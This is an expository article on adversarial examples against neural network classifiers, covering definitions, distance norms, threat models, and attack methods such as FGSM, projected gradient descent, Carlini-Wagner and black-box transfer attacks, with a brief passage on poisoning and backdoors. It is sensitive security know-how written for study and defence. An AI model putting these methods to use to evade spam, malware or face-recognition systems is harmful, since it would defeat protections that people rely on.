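# Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks and the Case for Trustworthy System Design

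## Neural network classifiers and the discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output but a person would still judge the input the same way. The best-known cases are photographs. Mądry and Kolter's tutorial *Adversarial Robustness* shows a picture of a pig that an image-recognition network labels "pig" with 91 percent confidence. After a faint pattern of computed noise is added, the picture still looks like the same pig, but the network labels it "airliner" with 99 percent confidence. Researchers have produced comparable inputs for spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognition. Whether this weakness is a reason to distrust systems that contain neural networks, and what their designers should do about it, depends on how the errors arise, which depends on what a classifier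 computes.

### Images, scores and gradients

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits long used as a test case, consists of greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Colour images need three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so each 32 × 32 photograph in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide the values by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1. An image is then a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a slight alteration moves the point a short distance.

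A classifier is a function from such a list to a set of scores, one for each class (ten for digits). The class with the highest score is the predicted label. A neural network builds this function out of neurons. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed "activation function", normally a nonlinear one, to the sum. The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next. A last step, the softmax, commonly turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. These are the "confidence" figures in the pig example, but the construction does not guarantee that predictions with a figure of 99 percent are right 99 percent of the time.

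Training sets the weights using a loss function, which measures how far the output is from the correct label. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training aims to make the average loss over many labelled examples small. It uses the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

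The same machinery yields a second gradient. Hold the weights fixed and treat the pixels as the variables: the input gradient has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Mądry and Kolter set the two uses side by side, with θ for the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for a change to the image:

- training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)
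- attack: choose δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

A two-pixel image can illustrate the effect. A classifier computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ and outputs class A when the score is positive and class B otherwise. The image (0.50, 0.70) has a score of 0.10, so it falls in class A. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is the pair of weights, (3, −2), so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second both lower the score. Changing each by 0.03 gives the image (0.47, 0.73), which has a score of −0.05 and falls in class B. This gradient is the same for every image because the classifier is linear. A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, so an attacker has to recompute it at each step.

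### Measuring the size of a change

Calling a change "slight" requires a way to measure it. Suppose an attack on a four-pixel image raises the first pixel by 0.03, lowers the third by 0.04, and leaves the other two alone. The L0 norm is the number of values changed, which is 2. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.04. Some early work also uses the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the changes, which is 0.07. The choice of norm affects how the altered image looks. In *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) note that attacks under an L2 or L∞ limit normally change every pixel a little and resemble a blur, while attacks under an L1 limit change a few pixels a lot, like grains of salt and pepper.

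The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that an attacker may make. A common choice for small colour photographs is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, each value may rise or fall by at most 8, about 3 percent of the range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Hardly anyone would notice that change in a single pixel. But the budget applies to each value separately, and an attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full amount at once, which gives a change with an L2 length of about 1.74. Each value has 17 permitted whole-number settings (fewer near black or white), so the number of permitted images around one photograph has about 3,780 digits, far too many to try one by one.

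### What test accuracy measures

Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct labels it gives on labelled data held back from training. Petersen and Zech state the assumption behind this measure, which is that the training examples and all later inputs are independent draws from the same probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. If this holds, test accuracy estimates accuracy on new inputs rather precisely. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 98 percent, the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points either way.

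However, the estimate is an average over inputs that arise by chance, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. A model could score 98 percent and still mislabel an image very close to each one in the test set, as long as those neighbouring images almost never occur by chance.

### Spam, malware and the first gradient attacks

Researchers working on spam met this problem first. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that standard methods assume the process generating the data is independent of the classifier, whereas spammers rewrite their messages in response to the classifier. The paper argued that methods for data that drift over time do not solve the problem, because they do not allow the drift to depend on the classifier.

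The attack targeted naive Bayes, then the usual method for spam filtering. Naive Bayes weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The data were 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer knew all the weights and could add up to 20 words to a message, starting with those most typical of legitimate mail. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter still missed 408.

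Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that took the spammer's best strategy into account. It missed only 93 of the messages with added words, but they built it with exact knowledge of that strategy. In a longer simulation, both sides kept adapting, and with the heaviest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filter's performance swung between two values and never settled.

Naive Bayes of this kind is a linear classifier. It adds up weighted evidence, so anyone who knows the weights can see which words to add. Many researchers therefore hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli describe how Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on 0.025 percent of the malicious files, and they suggested that the detector was robust because it used a complex transformation that was hard to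 invert. Biggio and Roli reject this explanation. The attack could evade linear classifiers but was too simple for nonlinear ones, so its failure was little evidence of how a better attack would perform. An attacker also does not need to invert the transformation, because the input gradient gives the direction in which the output changes fastest.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) applied that idea in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013 with Šrndić and Laskov among its authors. For their first demonstration, they trained a linear support vector machine (a method that separates two classes by the widest possible margin) on 100 MNIST images to tell a 3 from a 7. They then altered a 3 step by step along the gradient, limiting the total change to 5,000 grey levels, or a little over 6 per pixel on average. The classifier labelled the result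 a 7, although it only weakly resembled one.

The more serious test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the classifiers judged by counts of structural keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so the attack could only add keywords. With the detection threshold set so that 0.5 percent of harmless files raised a false alarm, 5 to 10 additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Nonlinear ones took more additions to evade, and neural networks at first seemed much more robust than either. Biggio and colleagues traced this apparent robustness largely to a shortcoming of the attack, whose search stalled after a few steps in flat regions of the network's output function, where the gradient is close to zero. Once they added a term that steered the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, many of the stalled attacks could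 proceed.

These attacks could make visible changes, as long as the malicious PDF still worked as malware and the spam remained readable.

### The findings of Szegedy and colleagues

According to Biggio and Roli, Christian Szegedy and his co-workers found imperceptible adversarial changes while trying to interpret what deep networks had learned. They searched for the smallest changes to an image that would alter its label, and expected to see the background or the structure of the object change. Instead, the altered images looked almost exactly like the originals to the human eye.

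Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported adversarial examples for three kinds of data. They trained several small classifiers on MNIST. For photographs, they used AlexNet, whose 2012 victory in the ImageNet recognition contest had drawn wide attention to deep learning. They also added a car classifier to a network with about one billion parameters that had been trained without labels on some 10 million images from YouTube. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, their procedure searched for approximately the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that would make the network assign that label while keeping every pixel value valid. It succeeded for every image they tried on every network.

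They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. They displayed a random selection of the altered photographs, all of which the network labeled "ostrich".

The MNIST experiments allow a closer comparison, because Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise to the same images. The fourth column below gives the average distortion at which a model labelled every training image wrongly. The last column gives the error after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A weight penalty is a term in the loss that discourages large weights, and an autoencoder is a network that first learns to reproduce its own input.

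| Model | Training error | Test error | Distortion for 100% error | Error under random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% |
| Linear, medium weight penalty | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 | 10.1% |
| Linear, very strong weight penalty | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 neurons | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% |
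| Autoencoder with 400 neurons | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% |

The contrast is clearest in the two networks with hidden layers, where random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, but a computed change of roughly 0.06 caused every image to be misclassified. Even when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, about half were still classified correctly. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size. Ordinary robustness checks had missed the problem because they added random noise, which almost never points in a harmful direction.

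The result was surprising because it contradicted an assumption that few people had thought to question, that a network would give a high probability to the correct class for every image within some small radius of a training image. Szegedy and colleagues call this a smoothness assumption. It is sensible for vision, because a change too small to see does not normally turn one object into another, and many older methods rely on it. Researchers had long discussed the seemingly harder problem of generalising to inputs far from the training examples, such as the same object from a new viewpoint, which may have very different pixel values. Deep networks' test accuracy showed that they handled this problem well, but they could still fail on images very close to the training examples.

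Some of the altered images also caused errors in networks with other architectures or other training data. Szegedy and colleagues had expected something like the natural explanation, that each network has a few accidental flaws from its particular training run. They said they did not know how often such images occur, and offered only a tentative guess at how the images could exist alongside good test results.

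ICLR (2024), a leading machine-learning conference, made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences. Biggio and Roli dispute that starting date. They counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures and related questions in the two years before their survey, and they complain that much of the new work rediscovered what people studying spam and malware already knew, including how attackers can use gradients to find an attack and use a substitute model when they have no access to the real one.

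## What counts as an adversarial example

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" for images with changes that people can hardly see, while earlier attacks on spam and malware filters made changes that anyone could notice. Later definitions differ on whether the change has to be small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err.

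Most research uses a narrower definition. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, start from an image x with correct label y, a classifier f, a distance measure D and a budget ε. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example of x (the survey's term is "adversarial sample") if it meets two conditions:

- D(x, x′) ≤ ε: the altered image is close to the original
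- f(x′) ≠ y: the classifier does not give it the original's label

If class A is correct for the two-pixel image (0.50, 0.70) from the previous section, then the image (0.47, 0.73) is an adversarial example of it under an L∞ budget of 0.03. Under a budget of 0.01, the original image has no adversarial example, because its score of 0.10 can fall by at most 0.05.

This definition applies the original image's label, y, to x′ without asking people to label x′. It assumes that a change within the budget never alters what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state this assumption explicitly in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Ideally, one would compare the classifier's output with the label people give x′, but that requires asking them about every altered image, whereas a computer can check the two conditions above instantly.

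Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, use a variant without a fixed budget, in which the aim is to find the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier give it a different label. Some change will do this for every image if the classifier uses more than one label, so the interesting result is how small the change can be.

### Pixel distance and what people see

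A norm compares two images pixel by pixel, which is not how people compare them. If a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels turn from white to black and another 20 from black to white. This change has an L0 norm of 40, an L2 norm of √40, or about 6.3, and an L∞ norm of 1, the largest possible, but the picture still shows the same line. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 pixels change. That change has an L0 norm of 20 and an L2 norm of at most √20, or about 4.5. Under both L0 and L2, turning this 3 into a 5 is therefore a smaller change than moving the line by one pixel.

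The same is true of photographs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but, for most images, a large change under any of these norms. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that when every image in the CIFAR-10 test set was paired with a slightly scaled, rotated and shifted copy, no pair fell within the usual norm budgets.

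Networks do make errors on such copies. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that a fixed one-pixel change that people cannot see fooled the networks of the time in 30 percent of cases. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Shifman and Weiss tested newer networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They cut a 224 × 224 pixel window out of a slightly larger picture and moved the window by one pixel, as if the camera had turned a little. Across five widely used networks, a random one-pixel move changed the label of 2 to 6 percent of the photographs, and the most harmful one changed 6 to 15 percent. The two studies used different procedures, so the fall from 30 percent is only a rough sign of progress.

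Some norms match human judgement of similarity better than others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows that two digits of different classes can be closer together in L0, L1 and L2 than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. For example, one 7 and one 9 in MNIST are 3.21 apart in L2, while changing every pixel of an image by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4. The order is correct in L∞, where the two digits are 0.996 apart and the noisy copy is 0.3 from the original.

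A limit on L∞ distance also fails to guarantee that an image keeps its true label when the limit is large. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST digits with an automatic procedure that moved each one towards a similar image of another digit, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, 37 percent of the automatic alterations and 88 percent of the manual ones succeeded.

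A classifier is too stable if its output stays the same when a change to an image alters the true class. Tramèr and colleagues call the altered image an invariance adversarial example. They tested their images on a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87 percent of the MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On the automatically altered digits, the network's output matched the original label 96 percent of the time but people's labels only 63 percent of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12 percent of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but the changes it covers include some that turn one digit into another.

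A better distance measure would not remove the problem. If a measure always placed an image closer to every member of its own class than to any member of another class, one labelled image per class would be enough to classify any other image, because the nearest labelled image would always have the right label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

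For photographs, the usual budgets are further below the size of change that alters what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 and 32/255 altered what people saw in CIFAR-10 images, which is three to four times the common budget of 8/255. At 8/255, the assumption behind the definition looks safe, and the definition's main defect is that it leaves out harmless-looking changes such as shifts and rotations.

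### Whose judgement decides what is wrong

The second condition needs a standard of correctness. For malware, the standard is what the file does when it runs. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where a model should be right even if people in a hurry would get it wrong. An altered photograph has no such external standard, because it no longer records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues therefore use the label people gave the unaltered original. That label would be a poor reference if the perturbation also changed what people see, so they tested whether it does.

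The researchers added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred images roughly as the retina does, then computed perturbations that fooled all ten at once. They thought a pattern that fools many models was more likely to work on a brain. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, which made them visible but left the object recognisable. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of masking patterns, and then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation vertically before adding it to the image. This kept its size and texture, but the flipped version changed the output of two test networks on fewer than 1.5 percent of images.

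People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was flipped. This was true of 22 of 35 participants in the cat and dog sessions and 23 of 32 in the vegetable sessions. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to see.

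Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reduced the perturbations to between 2 and 16 brightness levels and removed the time limit. In each of three experiments, about 390 people compared two altered copies of the same picture. One experiment used copies perturbed towards two different wrong classes, so a participant might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. People's choices between the same two pictures changed with the question, which rules out a simple preference for the sharper or less distorted copy.

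The effect was reliable but very small. With a change of 2 levels, people's choices agreed with the perturbation on 52 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. A network that was not used to compute the perturbations agreed with them on 85.3 percent. People asked to name the object in a single altered image made few errors, even at 16 levels. The judgement of a person who has time to look is therefore still a usable reference for perturbations of this size, although the perturbations are not quite the meaningless noise they appear to be.

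### Related failures

Random noise rarely pushes an image over a class boundary. When it does so within the budget, the resulting image meets both of Ren and colleagues' conditions, even though nobody searched for it.

A naturally difficult photograph, such as one of a dog in thick fog, has no unaltered original, so the narrow definition does not apply to it. Under the broad definition, it becomes an adversarial example if an attacker chooses it because the model misclassifies it. Ren and colleagues go beyond their own formal definition when they describe "unrestricted" adversarial samples, which an image-generating network produces from scratch. These samples depict one class, but the model labels them as another, and they are not close to any existing image.

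Other images mean nothing to people, but a network labels them confidently. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutated images and kept the version that scored highest for each class. By the 200th generation, it had produced images resembling television static that a digit classifier with a test error of 0.94 percent labeled with a median confidence of 99.99 percent. Mutating individual pixels worked less well against AlexNet. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59 percent, although the images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99 percent. A second method, which evolved regular patterns, reached a median of 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations.

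Such an image has no correct label among the available classes. A classifier with ten outputs has to choose one, but it could give each about 10 percent confidence, so its error is being nearly certain. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit classifier with an extra class for these images, but even after many rounds they could still evolve new images that fooled it.

Researchers disagree about whether people find any meaning in these pictures. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the machine's label, even for images that looked like static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak. People seemed to be making educated guesses from features such as colour and the short list of permitted answers, and agreement fell to near chance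 when the researchers controlled for these factors. In any case, guessing which label a machine would choose is easier than recognising an object.

An adversarial patch confines the change to one region, such as the frame of a pair of glasses, but allows any change within it. The patch is visible, and a small L∞ budget would exclude it. It counts as an adversarial example here because a person can still recognise the face behind the glasses.

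Poisoning changes the model instead of the input. The attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) places adversarial examples at the deployment stage, after the model is trained, and poisoning at the training stage, when an attacker inserts or modifies training data or tampers with the weights. A backdoor attack needs access at both stages because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input to trigger the error. Ren and colleagues list one such method, the "Trojan patch", alongside ordinary patches, although it works only because the attacker has retrained the model to respond to it.

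### Threat models

A threat model is a description of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Serban and colleagues divide attacks by goal into untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, such as "ostrich" for Szegedy and colleagues' images.

The attacker's capabilities include the changes it can make. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases, from the most restricted attacker to the least:

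| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguised face, at an entrance with both cameras and guards |
| Any input with a required content or function | Spam or working malware |
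| Any input at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

A norm budget comes closest to the first case. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a convincing real system to attack in that case and found none. Attackers may prefer a subtle change, but they can usually make a more obvious one or start from a different input. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture oddly because viewers will put up with it.

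Attackers may know everything about a model or almost nothing. In Ren and colleagues' scheme, a white-box attacker has the model's architecture and all its weights, a gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, and a black-box attacker knows neither and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Definitions of gray-box vary. NIST also uses the term for an attacker who has the weights but not the training data, and Serban and colleagues note that many researchers treat gray-box attacks as a kind of black-box attack. Black-box access also varies, since some systems return a full set of scores and others only a label, and some limit the number of queries.

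It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can design an adaptive attack against that defence. Gilmer and colleagues argue that defences were repeatedly proposed and broken partly because researchers did not state in their papers which order they assumed.

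Without these details, the claim that a model is "robust" cannot be tested. One testable claim is that a model correctly classifies a stated share of CIFAR-10 test images against an attacker who has the weights, wants any wrong label, and may change each value by up to 8/255. A model that meets this standard may still fail against other attackers. Ren and colleagues report that networks trained to resist L∞ attacks remain vulnerable to attacks under other norms. Shifman and Weiss tested a network whose design guarantees the same output under circular shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side reappears on the other. An ordinary one-pixel shift, with new scenery entering at the edge, could still change its label on 2.7 percent of photographs. The usual testing tools may also be less reliable for other kinds of attack. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom,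 Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that gradient-based searches do not reliably find the most harmful rotation or shift.

Making a model more resistant to one attacker can make it less resistant to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for a simplified task with two classes, in which one pixel is a strong clue to the class and many others are weak clues. A model that relies on the strong pixel can withstand small changes to every pixel, but it fails when an attacker shifts the image by up to three pixels in each direction, which can move the strong pixel to any of 49 positions. A model that ignores all 49 positions withstands the shift but depends on the weak clues, which small changes to every pixel can overwhelm.

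## How adversarial perturbations are computed

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute the input gradient directly. The simplest attack takes one step along this gradient, and stronger attacks take many. An attacker without the weights has to compute the gradient on another model or estimate it from the target's outputs.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a small change δ to an image x with n pixel values, the loss is approximately linear in the change:

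loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the entries of the input gradient at x. The attacker wants the largest possible sum but may move each value by at most ε. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately, raising a value by the full ε where its gradient entry is positive and lowering it by ε where the entry is negative. The sum is then ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), and no other permitted change makes it larger. The altered image is

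x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

where "sign" replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient per image.

A linear score shows how much the choice of signs matters. Suppose a classifier computes a score from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. Under a budget of 8/255, FGSM moves each value by about 0.0314, which changes the score by about 0.00063. FGSM chooses the signs so that every change lowers the score, for a total drop of about 1.93. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class and starts at 1, the model's probability for that class falls from 73 to 28 percent.

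Now suppose a coin toss decides the sign of each change. Most of the contributions cancel, so their sum is zero on average, with a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.00063, or about 0.035. The two perturbations are equally large in both L∞ and L2, but FGSM moves the score √3,072 (about 55) times as far as a typical random perturbation. A random perturbation would match FGSM only if all 3,072 tosses gave the signs FGSM uses, which has a probability of about 1 in 10⁹²⁵.

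For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, so FGSM finds the most harmful change within the L∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. With a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose to 99 percent. The method is only approximate for a deep network, but the same budget still caused one such network to misclassify 89.4 percent of the MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. They take this as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way. Training the network on images with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel only reduced its error rate under FGSM to 86.2 percent.

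### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The linear approximation is good only near the point where the attacker computed the gradient. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction before a full-sized step is complete. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the procedure is as follows:

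1. Random start: change every pixel value by a random amount within the budget.
2. Step: compute the gradient at the current image and move each value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Projection: move any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repetition: return to the second step, for a fixed number of rounds.

For example, a pixel might have a value of 120 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The random start might move it to 125. If the gradient entry for this pixel is positive for the next two steps, they take it to 127 and then 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If changes to other pixels then reverse the sign of this entry, the next step takes it down to 126. FGSM would have set the pixel to 112 or 128, depending on the sign of the gradient at the original image. Ren and colleagues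 describe PGD as a generalisation of the basic iterative method (BIM), an earlier attack that also repeats FGSM in small steps.

The additional steps matter most against networks that already have some resistance to attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on adversarial examples, using a budget of 8/255. The network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly, 56.1 percent after FGSM, 50.0 percent after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8 percent after 20. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

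Because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the budget, a search may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher peaks than PGD. They acknowledged that the experiments cannot rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss.

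Restarts still help a little. On their resistant MNIST network, an attack with 40 steps from one starting point reduced accuracy to 93.2 percent, and one with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points reduced it to 89.3 percent. The second attack computes up to 2,000 gradients per image, while FGSM computes one.

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD start with a budget and try to raise the loss as far as possible within it. Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t can be written as:

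minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every pixel value remaining valid

A gradient method cannot use the label condition directly, because the label jumps from one class to another and gives no indication of how close the image is to a boundary. The attack therefore replaces the condition with a penalty h, which falls as the image gets closer to the target class:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ)

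The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making it succeed, and the attacker tries several values. Szegedy and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss for the target label as the penalty and minimised the total with L-BFGS, the general-purpose optimisation algorithm the attack is named after. This would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (shaped like a single bowl), but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is only an approximation.

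Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept this objective but compared seven penalties. The worst, cross-entropy, produced changes about three times as large as those from the best. They traced the problem to the constant c. Near the original image, the gradient of the cross-entropy penalty was tiny, so c had to be huge for the search to move. Closer to the target class, the gradient grew rapidly, and with the same c, the size of the change then had almost no effect on the search.

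Their preferred penalty is the highest pre-softmax score of any other class minus the pre-softmax score of the target class. It is set to zero once the target class leads, because the attack has then succeeded. A binary search looks for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and searches over w.

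Minimum-distance attacks find smaller perturbations than FGSM partly because they can distribute the change unevenly. For example, a linear score over 100 pixels might give one pixel a weight of 1 and the other 99 a weight of 0.01. To lower the score by 0.2, FGSM has to change every pixel by about 0.1, for an L2 length of about 1.0. Putting nearly all of the change into the heavily weighted pixel lowers the score by the same amount with an L2 length of 0.2. Under the L∞ norm this advantage disappears, because equal changes are already the best choice for a linear score. Recomputing the gradient still helps, as Carlini and Wagner's results show. The table gives the average L∞ size of successful perturbations towards a randomly chosen label, with the success rate in brackets. FGSM could use whatever budget worked best for each image.

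| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Repeated FGSM in small steps | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |

Most of the improvement over FGSM comes from taking repeated steps. When any wrong label counted as success, all three attacks succeeded on every ImageNet photograph with an average change of 0.004, or about one brightness level out of 255. FGSM is therefore weak mainly when the attack must produce a particular label.

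Carlini and Wagner also built a version for the L0 norm. It runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, fixes that pixel at its original value, and repeats until the attack fails. On ImageNet, changing an average of 48 of an image's 89,401 pixels was enough to cause a misclassification. Their L2 and L∞ attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

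### Borrowing a gradient from another model

An attacker does not need an exact gradient. In the linear example with 3,072 inputs, an attacker who guessed only 60 percent of the gradient's signs correctly would move the score by about 0.39, or 11 times the typical effect of random signs. A gradient from a different model can be accurate enough if the two models respond to similar patterns. An adversarial example that was made for one model and also fools another is said to transfer.

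Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer against a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. The service had trained the classifier automatically on MNIST images that the researchers uploaded, and it showed them only the label for each image they submitted. The researchers started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, had the service label them, and trained a substitute network on those labels. They then copied each image, shifted the copy by 0.1 per pixel along the substitute's gradient, and had the service label the copies too. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds.

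The finished substitute labeled only 67 percent of MNIST test digits correctly, but when the researchers used it to compute FGSM perturbations with a budget of 0.3, the hosted classifier misclassified 78.72 percent of the altered images. Training the substitute from 150 real MNIST digits instead raised this to 84.24 percent. The budget is large, but people could still read the digits. The substitute's architecture had only a limited effect on how well its examples transferred, and its accuracy predicted transfer poorly.

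Transfer is less reliable for the smallest perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues computed minimal changes for two MNIST networks that differed only in width. Changes made for the narrower network fooled the wider one on 6.6 percent of images, and changes made for the wider network fooled the narrower one on 20.3 percent. Larger random noise fooled neither, so the transfer was real but limited. A minimal change takes the image just across one network's class boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further away. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a setting that requires the target class to lead by a chosen margin, which produces larger changes that transfer better. Combining several models also helps. Ren and colleagues report that an attack that used the gradients of a group of models, and carried over part of the previous direction at each step, won both the targeted and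 untargeted contests at a 2017 competition.

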